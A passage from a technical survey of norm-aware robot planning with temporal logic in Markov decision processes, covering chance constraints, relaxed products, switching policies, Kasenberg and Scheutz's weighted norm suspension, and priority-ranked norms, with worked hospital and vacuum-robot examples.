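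| Risk limit $\gamma$ | Finished | Collided | Unfinished after 500 steps | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 91.0% | none | 9.0% | 132.2 |
| 0.1 | 87.2% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 118.1 |
| 0.2 | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.1% | 110.5 |
| 0.3 | 69.2% | 30.8% | none | 104.6 |
| 0.4 | 58.3% | 41.7% | none | 98.3 |

The paper's text puts the share of collisions at about $1-\gamma$, but the results match $\gamma$. The planner comes close to the limit every time because riskier routes have lower costs. Raising the limit from 0 to 0.1 reduces the cost by 11% and causes 99 collisions in the 1,000 runs. An engineer who sets a limit of 0.1 as a safety margin will therefore get a collision rate near 0.1, not the much lower rate they expected.

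When a task is bound to fail eventually, no policy can keep the probability of failure within a limit below 1. Guo and Zavlanos give the example of a robot that moves back and forth between a base and a cell that contains an obstacle with probability 0.01. Its task is to keep returning to the base forever and never collide. The robot has about an even chance of making 69 trips without a collision, but its chance of never colliding is zero.

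They therefore plan one round of the patrol at a time and add a penalty $D$ for a collision:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[\text{cost of the round}]+D\cdot\Pr{}^{\pi}(\text{collision during the round})$$

If the robot fails with probability at most $\gamma_1$ before the patrol starts and at most $\gamma_2$ in each round, it completes $N$ rounds without failing with probability at least $(1-\gamma_1)(1-\gamma_2)^N$. With $\gamma_1=0.1$ and $\gamma_2=0.05$, this lower bound is about 54% for ten rounds.

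The result depends heavily on the penalty. In another set of 1,000 simulations, with one base surrounded by cells that might contain obstacles, 106 runs failed at a penalty of 300, 888 at 280, and 997 at 270. A collision ends the round and avoids the cost of the remaining driving, so colliding lowers the total cost once the penalty is less than the cost avoided. Lacerda and colleagues avoid this perverse incentive by ranking cost last.

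Planners usually stop the robot after a violation, but Guo and Zavlanos let it continue. They choose an action that leads back to a state where the task is still possible, preferring actions that require the automaton to ignore as few facts as possible. The robot then resumes its patrol, which is reasonable if the violation was minor, such as bumping into a tripod.

### Relaxing an impossible task

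The method for patrols that must eventually fail still needs at least one path that satisfies the task, even if the robot cannot be sure of following it. When walls surround one of the bases, no such path exists and the method returns no plan. *Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) handles this case by changing the product MDP. Normally the automaton reads the facts that are true where the robot is. In the relaxed product, the planner chooses both the robot's action and the facts that the automaton reads, with a penalty for any difference between those facts and the true ones. Lahijanian and colleagues edited facts in a similar way to compute the distance to satisfaction, but in a setting where each action has only one possible outcome.

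The violation cost of a move is

$$c_V=p_L(s',l')\cdot\mathrm{Dist}\big(L(s),\mathcal{X}(q,q')\big)$$

where $\mathcal{X}(q,q')$ contains the sets of facts that really allow the automaton to go from $q$ to $q'$, $\mathrm{Dist}$ measures how far the actual facts are from them, and $p_L(s',l')$ is the probability that the next place $s'$ has the labels $l'$. Cai and colleagues combine this with the ordinary cost of the action, $c_A$, and minimise the long-run average:

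$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n}c_A\cdot\max\{e^{\beta c_V},1\}\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr{}^{\pi}(\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,\textit{accepting})\ge\gamma$$

A move without a violation keeps its ordinary cost. With $\beta=100$, the value used in their experiments, a violation cost of 0.1 multiplies the ordinary cost by about 22,000. They prove that the relaxed product always contains a region where the robot can keep returning to accepting states, and that the robot can still complete a feasible task there without any violation cost.

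Their tests used a robot that had to keep collecting items at a pickup station and taking them to three upload stations. Obstacles might surround the second station. When that station was available with probability 0.3 and each obstacle was present with probability 0.2, the robot still went there. When the obstacles' probability rose to 0.8, it skipped the station. It also skipped the station when the obstacles were certain to be present, a case in which the method of Guo and Zavlanos gives no plan. In a simulated office, the robot had to serve six rooms repeatedly. After two were closed, it served the other four, and it avoided a sloping corridor to save energy.

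A large $\beta$ makes the planner avoid the biggest single violations. Cai and colleagues state that it makes reducing the average violation cost the first priority, but this does not hold in general. For example, suppose all actions of two policies cost 1. The first policy has a violation cost of 0.5 at every step, so its average is 0.5. The second has a violation cost of 1 at two steps in five and none at the others, so its average is 0.4. With $\beta=100$, the combined cost is $e^{50}$ for the first policy and about $0.4\,e^{100}$ for the second, so the planner chooses the first, even though its average violation cost is higher. Avoiding the biggest violations may suit some norms better than minimizing the average would.

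Multiplying by the cost of the action has the stranger effect of making the same violation count more during some moves than others. In the grid experiments, moving right costs 4 and moving down costs 2, so a violation counts twice as much when the robot is moving right.

A long-run average also gives no weight to a single event. If the robot hits someone once and then patrols perfectly forever, its average violation cost is zero. Cai and colleagues partly avoid this by adding the total cost from before the repeating patrol begins, with a weight that the user sets.

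Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton*, adapt the relaxed product to a robot that does not know the transition probabilities and has to learn by trial and error. The robot receives rewards for reaching accepting states and penalties for violations. Its first aim is to satisfy the relaxed task, and its second is to reduce the discounted violation cost:

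$$J_V=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}\,c_V(s_i,a_i,s_{i+1},\phi)\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor instead of a probability limit. A single collision now adds to the discounted total.

### Two tasks and a policy that switches

Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, keep two tasks apart instead of joining them into one formula. Both are co-safe. The planner maximises the probability of completing $\phi$, while the probability of completing $\psi$ must reach a threshold $\tau$:

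$$\max_{\pi}\Pr{}^{\pi}(\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr{}^{\pi}(\psi)\ge\tau$$

The best policy may need both memory and randomness. The paper's smallest example has two equally likely starting states and a threshold of 0.9. Suppose $\phi$ means entering a storeroom, which the robot can never leave, and $\psi$ means reaching a charging dock.

From its starting place, the robot can enter the storeroom at once or try to reach the dock. Each try succeeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. After a successful try, the robot returns to its starting place. It should keep trying until it has reached the dock and then enter the storeroom, which completes both tasks with certainty. A policy that depends only on the robot's place and the time cannot do this, because they don't determine whether the robot has already been to the dock.

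From the second place, the robot must permanently choose one destination. It should pick the dock with probability 0.8 and the storeroom with probability 0.2. Overall, it reaches the dock with probability $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.8=0.9$ and the storeroom with probability $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.2=0.6$.

Xuan and Wang prove that for any policy, some switching policy does at least as well on both tasks. A switching policy starts with a mixture that balances the two tasks. As soon as the robot completes one, it switches to the policy most likely to complete the other.

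The proof treats the periods before and after the first success separately. A completed co-safe task stays complete, so after the first success the robot loses nothing by pursuing only the other task. Before the first success, the probabilities depend only on the average number of times the robot takes each action in each state, and a randomised policy without further memory can reproduce those averages. The product of the MDP with both automata records which tasks are complete, so the whole switching policy needs no memory beyond the current product state. Standard results on constrained MDPs do not cover this case because they usually assume discounting or a single set of target states.

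A linear program finds the mixture. Xuan and Wang tested it on a grid of 20 cells, where $\phi$ was to visit A and then B, and $\psi$ was to visit C. The routes to B and C ran between barriers, and the robot could slip sideways into them and get trapped. The policy most likely to complete $\phi$ already met any threshold up to about 0.21. Higher thresholds reduced the robot's chance of reaching B, and no policy could meet a threshold above 0.64. The mixture was random in only one cell, and solving for each threshold took about two milliseconds. The grid is tiny, so these times are weak evidence of how fast the method would run in a hospital, but the proof holds for any finite MDP.

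### Progress and wrongdoing

Closeness to an accepting state is a suitable measure of partial success for an errand. A robot that has checked two offices out of three has done more of its job than one that has checked none, even if the exact numbers are debatable. Prohibitions are harder to handle because a standing ban such as $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{struck}$ is not co-safe, so neither Lacerda and colleagues nor Xuan and Wang can use it directly. An engineer has to attach it to an errand, for example as $\neg\textit{struck}\;\mathbf{U}\;\textit{bedside}$, and the ban then matters only because breaking it makes the errand fail.

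Let $a$ in the small automaton mean striking a person instead of entering the quiet ward. Every distance in the table stays the same. Suppose patient C's door turns out to be locked, so the robot can no longer complete the task. The only way to patient B is a corridor where the robot will strike someone with probability 0.5. Waiting makes no progress, while driving makes an expected progress of 1/8, so the planner sends the robot down the corridor. It would do so at any collision probability below 1. If the robot reaches patient B safely, no further progress is possible, so the method gives it no reason to avoid people on the way back.

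Counting increases in distance as negative progress would not solve this. Striking someone would carry a penalty of 4.5 before the first visit and 4.75 after it, because the robot would have more progress to lose. In the office patrol, whose automaton has nine states, the penalty for blocking the fire exit at the start would be 8.5, so the same kind of breach would count as worse simply because the errand had more rooms.

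Switching has a related problem. If $\psi$ is to reach the bedside without striking anyone, the robot completes $\psi$ on arrival and then pursues only $\phi$. Dropping $\psi$ is fine for the medicine, which stays delivered, but the people in the corridor still need protection. Adding the ban on striking people to $\phi$ would help, but a collision would again count only as a failed errand.

A prohibition needs its own penalty, which applies whenever the robot breaks it, regardless of what the robot has already achieved. Tůmová's weights provide this when outcomes are certain. The violation cost of Cai and colleagues comes closer under uncertainty, but its formula has no separate weight for each rule, so it cannot represent striking a patient as 500 times as bad as taking a step in the quiet ward.

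## Suspending norms at a price in a Markov decision process, 2017 to 2018

Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz, at Tufts University, combined weights on individual norms with planning under uncertainty. Their planner adds a norm's weight to a running total at every step on which the agent suspends that norm, and minimises the expected total. It can therefore count six steps in the quiet ward as six small breaches, and weight striking a patient 500 times as heavily as one such breach.

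Earlier work on norms in MDPs had instead penalised agents by changing the world they acted in. In 2010, Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, in *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, modelled a self-interested agent that breaks a norm whenever it expects a higher reward from doing so than from complying. A norm specifies a forbidden or required action, the state where it applies, and the reaction to a breach, which can take actions away from the agent or change where its actions lead. The agent plans with two copies of its world, one as usual and one with the reaction in force. If enforcers detect a breach with probability $P$, the agent continues in the second copy with probability $P$ and in the first with probability $1-P$.

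A hospital could use this model to predict what a robot will do if staff lock it out of the lifts after catching it in the quiet ward. If nobody is watching at night, $P$ is zero, the norm has no effect on the robot's plans, and the robot drives through the ward whenever that is quicker. Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2016), in *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes*, later extended the model to measure how detection and penalties affect behaviour. This helps someone design an enforcement system, but a robot should avoid hitting people even when nobody would notice. Kasenberg and Scheutz attach the weight to the norm itself, so a violation counts against a plan whether or not anyone detects it.

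### Keeping or suspending each norm

They first needed a measure of violation for a different purpose. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, try to work out which norm an agent is following by watching it. A yes-or-no measure is too crude for this, because it gives the same score to a run that breaks $\mathbf{G}\,p$ once and a run in which $p$ never holds. They therefore adapted the weighted skipping of the deterministic planners. The violation cost of a run $\tau$ is the smallest discounted number of steps that one must delete to make the rest satisfy the formula:

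$$\mathrm{Viol}_\phi(\tau)=\min_{N\,:\,\tau\setminus N\,\models\,\phi}\ \sum_{t\in N}\gamma^{t}$$

Their 2018 paper on norm conflicts turns this measure into a planner for several norms. Each norm is a pair $\langle w,\phi\rangle$, a positive weight and an LTL formula. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. If it keeps the norm, the norm's automaton reads the new labels as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state and the agent pays the weight. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the result a conflict resolution automaton:

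| Choice | Next automaton state | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep | $\delta(q,\sigma)$ | 0 |
| Suspend | $q$ | $w$ |

Here $q$ is the automaton's current state and $\sigma$ is the set of facts true at the new step. As with Tůmová's skipped steps, the hospital robot incurs a penalty of 1 for each step in the quiet ward, and the norm applies again once the robot leaves.

The states of the product MDP are the usual $(s,q_1,\dots,q_n)$, but an action now contains the ordinary action and one choice per norm, $(a,\tilde a_1,\dots,\tilde a_n)$. Apart from one complication about runs that never end, the planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost:

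$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\sum_{i\,:\,\tilde a_{i,t}=\text{suspend}}w_i\Big]$$

They also add a dummy state before the first real one so that the agent can suspend a norm for its starting state, which may already break the norm.

Suspending one norm does not change what the other automata read. If the hospital robot hits someone and suspends the norm against collisions for that step, the norm requiring it to call a nurse after a collision still applies. Breaking both norms carries a larger penalty than breaking only the first, whatever positive weights they have. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) uses weights to handle contrary-to-duty obligations for the same reason.

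In *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, Kasenberg (2018) defines a norm conflict as a situation in which the probability of obeying every norm is zero. When the crowded corridor is open, the hospital robot is not in a conflict by this definition, since it has a 99% chance of obeying every norm. The planner still handles this case because it minimises expected cost whether or not there is a conflict.

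### Planning for runs that never end

Kasenberg and Scheutz use LTL over infinite sequences, so a run of an automaton has no last step at which to check whether a norm has held. They therefore use deterministic Rabin automata, each of which has one or more pairs of sets of states, $(\mathrm{Fin},\mathrm{Inf})$. A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it visits the states in $\mathrm{Fin}$ only finitely often and some state in $\mathrm{Inf}$ infinitely often. For $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{struck}$, the state *broken* is in $\mathrm{Fin}$ and the state *intact* is in $\mathrm{Inf}$.

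The planner then looks for end components of the product MDP. An end component is a set of states, with a set of allowed actions for each, in which the allowed actions can take the agent from any state to any other but never out of the set. If the agent keeps choosing every allowed action with some nonzero probability, it will visit every state in the component infinitely often. The component is accepting if visiting all its states infinitely often would make the automata accept. Once the agent enters an accepting component, it can therefore satisfy all its norms, except at the steps where it takes a penalty to suspend one.

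To find the cheapest behaviour, the planner uses value iteration, a standard method for MDPs. It starts with a guess of the cost from each state $x$ and repeatedly replaces the guess with the cost of the best action $u$:

$$V(x)\leftarrow\min_{u}\sum_{x'}T(x,u,x')\,\big[W(x,u)+\gamma V(x')\big]$$

where $W(x,u)$ is the total weight of the norms that $u$ suspends. The planner does this twice:

1. It treats each accepting component as a small MDP of its own and computes the lowest expected cost of staying inside it forever.
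2. It runs value iteration on the whole product. States in accepting components start with the costs from the first round. All other states start at $\sum_i w_i/(1-\gamma)$, the cost of suspending every norm forever. If the agent can't reach an accepting component from some state, the planner never lowers that state's cost.

The fixed maximum matters because the agent is otherwise penalised only for suspending norms. If the planner did not penalise dead ends, the agent could suspend no norms, let the automata move to *broken*, and incur no penalty. The 2017 paper gives this reason for using the same device.

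Value iteration can also choose behaviour that incurs little penalty but is not accepting. Suppose the hospital robot has to keep returning to its dock, $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,\textit{docked}$, and every route to the dock crosses the quiet ward. The robot incurs a penalty for crossing the ward but none at any step where it stays away, since it can always dock later. The policy with the lowest penalty is therefore to stay away forever, which violates the norm.

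Kasenberg and Scheutz deal with this by adding randomness. Inside an accepting component, the agent takes an optimal action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise a random allowed action, so it visits every state in the component infinitely often, including the dock. They note that the agent may act suboptimally with probability up to $\epsilon$. This could be serious, because an allowed action can be a collision paired with a suspension of the norm against collisions. The random choice ignores the weights, so a robot could strike someone because of a rule meant only to ensure that it eventually visits its dock.

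They found a method that works better in practice. The planner keeps only the lowest-cost actions in each component and searches again for accepting components among what is left. If it finds any, the agent can act in them without random, higher-cost detours. This worked in every domain they tried. It would not help the robot whose dock lies behind the ward, because the lowest-cost actions never take it to the dock.

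The result is a set of one or more best actions for each state. Another program can then choose among them, for instance to save time or battery power, without raising the violation cost.

### Deciding again after the fact

The best steps to skip can depend on what happens later, as with the weaving car that returns to the right lane for only two steps. With a weight of 1 and no discounting, its two possible repairs cost:

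| Steps outside so far | Suspend the steps outside | Suspend the two steps inside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |

Kasenberg and Scheutz let the agent reinterpret its history at every step. It keeps a list of all the product states it could be in, given what has actually happened and every possible choice of past suspensions. For each one it stores the lowest cost of the suspensions that lead there, $C_t$. It then assumes that it is in the state with the lowest combined past and future cost:

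$$x_t=\arg\min_{x}\ \big[\,C_t(x)+\gamma^{\,t+1}\,V^{*}(x)\,\big]$$

leaving out states from which it can't reach an accepting component. Here $V^*$ is the expected future cost from the second round of value iteration. If both interpretations of the car's history lead to the same future cost, the agent switches from the first repair to the second at the third step outside. It only needs to update the list at each step, so it doesn't have to search through its whole history again.

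Reinterpretation corrects the agent's record of the past, but it doesn't correct a plan that priced a risk wrongly in advance. In the 2017 paper, the agent sees the new state before it decides whether to suspend the norm. In the 2018 definition of the product MDP, it chooses the suspension together with the ordinary action, before it knows the outcome. This makes a large difference on the crowded hospital route, where the robot has a 0.01 probability of striking someone. Consider only the norm against collisions, with its weight of 500 and a discount factor of 0.99:

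- If the robot decides after seeing the outcome, it suspends the norm only when it hits someone. The expected cost is $0.01\times500=5$.
- If it suspends the norm in advance, it pays 500 even when nobody gets hurt.
- If it keeps the norm in advance, it has a 0.01 probability of reaching a dead end with a fixed cost of $500/(1-0.99)=50{,}000$. The expected cost is $0.99\times0.01\times50{,}000=495$.

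The 2018 definition therefore overstates the route's expected harm about a hundredfold. In the costs they report for their experiments, Kasenberg and Scheutz multiply each weight by the probability of the breach, which fits the 2017 order of events. An engineer building the planner should let the agent observe the outcome first.

### The vacuum robot

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested their planner on a simulated vacuum robot in a two-room home. A person starts in Room 2. At each step, the person moves to the other room with probability 0.125 and, in most scenarios, makes a mess with probability 0.2. Vacuuming for one step removes one unit of dirt and uses two units of battery power, and the robot has to dock to recharge. The robot also has ten units of "health", which it can lose by vacuuming dangerous things and cannot regain. The discount factor is 0.99.

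The robot has up to four norms:

| Norm | Formula | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep all rooms clean | $\mathbf{G}\,\textit{roomsClean}$ | 1 |
| Avoid damage to yourself | $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{robotDamaged}$ | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them come to harm | $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{injured}$ | 40,000 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | $\mathbf{G}\,(\neg\textit{talk}\;\mathbf{U}\;\neg\textit{talking})$ | 5 |

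In the first scenario, the robot has only the cleaning norm, which it can't satisfy because the person keeps making messes. It also has to recharge, or its battery will run out and it will never clean again. The planner suspends the norm while the robot docks, which incurs a much smaller penalty than suspending it forever. The robot moves between the rooms and vacuums for as long as it can before recharging.

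The other scenarios give it a choice between norms:

| Scenario | What the robot does | Cost | Alternative | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puddle | Waits for it to evaporate | 2.9701 | Vacuum it up | 200 |
| Broken glass | Vacuums it up | 200 | Ignore it for one step | at least 5,001 |
| Broken glass, with a warning possible | Warns the person and leaves the glass | 103.96 | Vacuum it up | 200 |

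The puddle would damage the robot but is harmless to people, and it evaporates in three steps. Waiting breaks the cleaning norm for those three steps, for a total penalty of $1+0.99+0.99^2=2.9701$. If the person makes a mess in the other room meanwhile, the robot goes and cleans it.

Broken glass doesn't go away by itself, and it injures the person each time they enter the room. Leaving the glass there for one step adds a penalty of 1 for the dirty floor and $40{,}000\times0.125=5{,}000$ for the risk of an injury. The robot vacuums up the glass and accepts the damage to itself.

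In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who can then enter the room safely, but the person may be on the phone. The robot takes one step to reach them, and they are still talking with probability 0.8, so the interruption has an expected cost of $5\times0.99\times0.8=3.96$. Leaving the glass on the floor forever adds a cost of $1/(1-0.99)=100$. The total of 103.96 is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the phone call and never cleans up the glass.

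These figures depend on how the engineer defines the labels. The robot never recovers lost health, so *robotDamaged* could reasonably stay true forever after the robot vacuums the glass. The damage would then add a penalty of 200 at every step, or 20,000 in total. Kasenberg and Scheutz count it once, so the label must be true only while the damage is happening. The same applies to *injured*.

They fairly describe the experiment as a proof of concept. It shows that the planner runs and makes sensible choices in a two-room simulation with weights they picked themselves. It hardly tests the temporal logic, because three of the norms only require a fact to be true or false at every step. The fourth essentially forbids talking during a phone call and requires every call to end eventually. An ordinary MDP with a penalty for each bad step would lead to the same choices. Kasenberg and Scheutz admit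 the same about the examples in their 2017 paper.

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) gives better evidence that the automata are useful. A simulated care robot should help a person if and only if the person's most recent signal was a request for care. The signals are rare, and the state of the world includes only the signal at the current step. The automaton stores the last signal, so the norm planner can demonstrate the right behaviour. The researchers gave these demonstrations to a program that tries to explain behaviour by rewards for individual states. In each of 500 trials, the program then did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of the steps.

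One objection is that an engineer could add the person's current wishes to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that nobody knows in advance which parts of the past will matter for a norm the robot has yet to learn. This reply is good for a robot that learns new norms, but weaker for one whose engineers write all its norms.

### How much depends on the discount factor

The robot that leaves broken glass on the floor forever does so because of the discount factor. At 0.99, an endless violation of the cleaning norm costs only 100, which is half the cost of damaging the robot once. At 0.995, it costs 200:

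| Discount factor | Interrupting the call | Glass on the floor forever | Total | Vacuuming now | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 3.96 | 100 | 103.96 | 200 | Warn and leave the glass |
| 0.995 | 3.98 | 200 | 203.98 | 200 | Vacuum |

With the same norms, weights and house, the choice changes when the discount factor crosses about 0.9949. Discount factors of 0.99 and 0.995 therefore lead to different choices, although both may seem to mean almost no discounting.

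The length of a time step can also change the robot's decision. Suppose an engineer runs the same simulation with steps half as long, and adjusts the discount factor to $\sqrt{0.99}\approx0.995$ to keep the discount per minute the same. The robot is now penalized twice as often per minute for the dirty floor, so it decides to vacuum. To prevent this, the engineer has to halve the weight of the cleaning norm but leave the weights for one-off harms unchanged. Reyes Castro and colleagues had avoided the problem in their planner for cars by multiplying the penalty by the duration of the violation.

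Discounting can make the robot accept a serious injury to a person if it happens late enough. Suppose the robot can remove the glass only at the first step, and it knows that the glass will injure somebody once, 600 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the injury counts for about 96. Adding 100 for the dirty floor brings the total for leaving the glass to about 196, less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot protects itself and lets the injury happen.

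Kasenberg and Scheutz use the discount factor to keep the cost of an endless run finite, but they call discounting future wrongs debatable. One of the two alternatives they consider is to plan for a fixed number of steps, which they say would be similarly short-sighted. In the scenario with the warning, a robot that plans 100 steps ahead without discounting would leave the glass, at a cost of 104, while one that plans 300 steps ahead would vacuum it up. An engineer can at least base the number of steps on something real, such as the length of the robot's shift.

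The other alternative is to minimise the long-run average cost per step. The robot would then remove the glass, because damage to itself happens once and averages out to zero, whereas a permanently dirty floor costs 1 at every step. But temporary violations would not matter, so the robot would have no reason to wait for the puddle to evaporate. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that some hybrid might work better but leave it to future research.

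### Where the weights come from

The researchers chose the weights of 1, 5, 200 and 40,000 themselves. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz propose computing weights from observed behaviour. Given a list of norms and examples of an agent's behaviour, their algorithm adjusts the weights until the best policy for those weights is as close as possible to the observed one. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the best policy, so behaviour can show only their ratios. It also shows little about norms that never came into conflict in the examples.

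The 2017 paper shows how luck can mislead an observer. In one experiment, an agent tries to keep the world in a good state, but each attempt succeeds with a probability of only 0.01. Kasenberg and Scheutz recorded three runs of ten steps, and the agent reached the good state only once. They then searched for the formula that best explained the runs, repeating the search 20 times. Searches based on what happened usually returned only a formula that is impossible to satisfy, while searches based on the actions the agent chose found the correct formula, $\mathbf{G}\,\textit{good}$, all 20 times.

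Even with good weights, the planner covers only part of what people mean by norms. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) compares several methods that constrain agents with LTL and finds that only Kasenberg and Scheutz's explicitly addresses normative reasoning, but criticises it for handling only conflicts between weighted norms that prescribe behaviour. Their method has no permissions, for example. Kasenberg and Scheutz mention a strict ranking of norms as an alternative, and Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues later added such a ranking in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (2019).

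### Duties to bring something about

Every norm in the vacuum experiment begins with "always". When the agent suspends such a norm at the right moments, the automaton stays in a good state, so an accepting component always exists. The construction doesn't work as well for a norm that only requires the agent to bring something about.

Suppose the hospital robot has the norm $\mathbf{F}\,\textit{delivered}$, and somebody has permanently locked the patient's door. The automaton starts in *pending* and moves to *done*, the only accepting state, when it reads *delivered*.

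| Choice | What the automaton reads | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep | a step without *delivered* | *pending* |
| Suspend | nothing | *pending* |

Even if the robot suspends the norm at every step and incurs the cost, the automaton never leaves *pending*, so the product MDP has no accepting component. The planner gives every state the same maximum cost and never lowers it. All actions then look equally bad and every policy ties, which is the problem the planner was meant to solve. Because the robot can't deliver the medicine, it also loses its reasons to obey its other norms, such as the one against hitting people in the corridor.

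An engineer can sometimes avoid this by rewriting the norm as a response to an event, such as $\mathbf{G}(\textit{ordered}\rightarrow\mathbf{F}\,\textit{delivered})$. If *ordered* is true only at the step when the order arrives, the robot can suspend the norm for that one step. The automaton then never reads the order, so it stays in its accepting state, and the robot incurs the weight only once.

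A delivery that is possible but costly causes a different problem. Suppose the door is open, but the only route to it goes through three cells of the quiet ward. With a weight of 1 for each step in the ward and a discount factor of 0.99, delivering the medicine immediately costs 2.9701. Waiting one step in the hall costs nothing and reduces the discounted cost of the delivery to 2.9404. The robot then faces the same choice again. In the limit, value iteration gives endless waiting a cost of zero.

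The fixed maximum doesn't prevent this, because the robot could still reach an accepting component at any time. The random actions don't prevent it either, because the robot takes them only inside accepting components. So the robot waits in the hall forever, although doing so would have a nonzero violation cost under Kasenberg and Scheutz's original definition. A deadline solves the problem, because the robot then incurs a violation cost for each step on which the medicine is late.

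These failures follow from the published equations, and the experiments could not have revealed them. The search in the 2017 paper also considered only formulas that begin with "always". In their 2019 paper, Kasenberg and colleagues take the simpler approach of counting an unmet "eventually" as a violation, without requiring the agent to reach an accepting run by skipping.

### The number of norms

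The planner takes exponential time and memory in the number of norms. Each norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton, as in any product MDP. It also doubles the number of actions, because the agent can combine each ordinary action with keeping or suspending that norm. For norms with two statuses each, the growth is:

| Norms | States multiplied by | Actions multiplied by | State–action pairs multiplied by |
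| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1 million | about 1.1 trillion |

Value iteration goes through all these pairs many times. Four norms are manageable in a house with two rooms, but even a small office has more than 20 rules. The search for norms in the 2017 paper is even slower because it builds and solves a new product for each candidate formula. In a cleaning world with only 77 states, the search took about nine hours when it evaluated the agent by its actions. Kasenberg and colleagues still described their 2020 planner as impractical for nontrivial domains.

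Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a robot could work out which norms are likely to matter and plan with only those. Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues, in *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning*, do something like this for norms that apply only in certain places or situations. They compute a separate policy for each set of norms that can be active together. The robot checks which norms are active in its current state and looks up the matching policy. In their simulated traffic example, a car has to plan with the stop sign norm only when it is near a stop sign. Adding a norm requires recomputing only the policies for sets that include it.

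However, switching between policies can trap the robot in a loop. One policy may send it from one state to another, where different norms apply and a second policy sends it straight back. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues have the robot check for repeated state-action pairs. When it detects a loop, it switches to a policy that accounts for all the norms involved.

Their method saves a lot of computation if most norms apply in separate situations, but none if all of them can be active together. The hospital robot's norm against striking people applies everywhere, so it would have to be part of every policy. A duty to call a nurse after a collision also stays in force as the robot moves between rooms, and the robot can only obey it if something keeps track of the collision.

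## Norms that cannot be traded against one another, 2019 to 2022

When norms have only weights, enough small breaches always outweigh a large one. In the vacuum experiment, injuring a person had a weight of 40,000 and a dirty floor had a weight of 1 per step. Without discounting, the planner would accept a guaranteed injury to avoid 40,001 steps of dirt. Someone who thinks no amount of dirt justifies an injury can't express this with those weights.

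In 2019, Kasenberg and colleagues therefore gave each norm a priority as well as a weight. Their planner can trade one norm against another only if both have the same priority, as with Tůmová's classes. The 2020 version also handles actions with uncertain results.

In their 2020 paper, Kasenberg and colleagues concede that weights could in principle have the same effect as separate priorities if each higher norm had a weight greater than the sum of all the lower ones. They prefer separate priorities because these are easier to specify and keep moral norms visibly distinct from ordinary preferences. A user may also not know how many objects the robot will encounter, and so how large a weight to set. Suppose a shopping robot earns 1 point for each item it brings home, and could bring home everything in the shop by breaking one lock. A weight of 10 on breaking locks would stop it from breaking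 the lock in a shop with nine items but not in one with eleven.

### From satisfaction levels to a ranking of policies

The 2020 planner accepts only safety and co-safe formulas, so it can use automata for finite sequences. When a run $\tau$ ends, each norm $\phi_i$ gets a satisfaction level:

$$\mathrm{Sat}(\phi_i,\tau)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \phi_i \text{ is co-safe and the run has fulfilled it}\\ -1 & \text{if } \phi_i \text{ is a safety formula and the run has broken it}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

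The levels of all $n$ norms form the satisfaction vector $\mathrm{Sat}(\Phi,\tau)$. Each norm also has a weight $w_i$ and a priority $z_i$, a whole number that is higher for more important norms.

The preference matrix $P$ combines the two. It has a row for each priority and a column for each norm. Column $i$ contains $w_i$ in row $z_i$ and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying $P$ by a satisfaction vector gives one weighted total per priority. (The paper sets the number of rows equal to the highest priority, which leaves no row for the priority 0 in its own example. The matrix needs one more.)

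To compare two vectors $v$ and $v'$, the planner computes $P(v-v')$ and looks at the highest-priority row that isn't zero. If the entry there is positive, $v$ is better. The full objective is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{Sat}(\Phi,\tau)\big],\ \succ_{z,w}\Big)$$

where $\succ_{z,w}$ is this comparison. The planner averages each norm's satisfaction level over the possible runs of a policy and then compares the averages.

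The shopping robot, for example, cannot afford the one object it should bring home. Its goal has priority 0, its ban on shoplifting has priority 1, and both have weight 1. Shoplifting gives the vector $(1,-1)$ and leaving empty-handed gives $(0,0)$, where the first entry is for the goal and the second is for the ban. Leaving is the better choice because it does better on the ban, which has the higher priority.

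The planner turns this into a sum of rewards by paying the agent the change in the satisfaction vector at each step:

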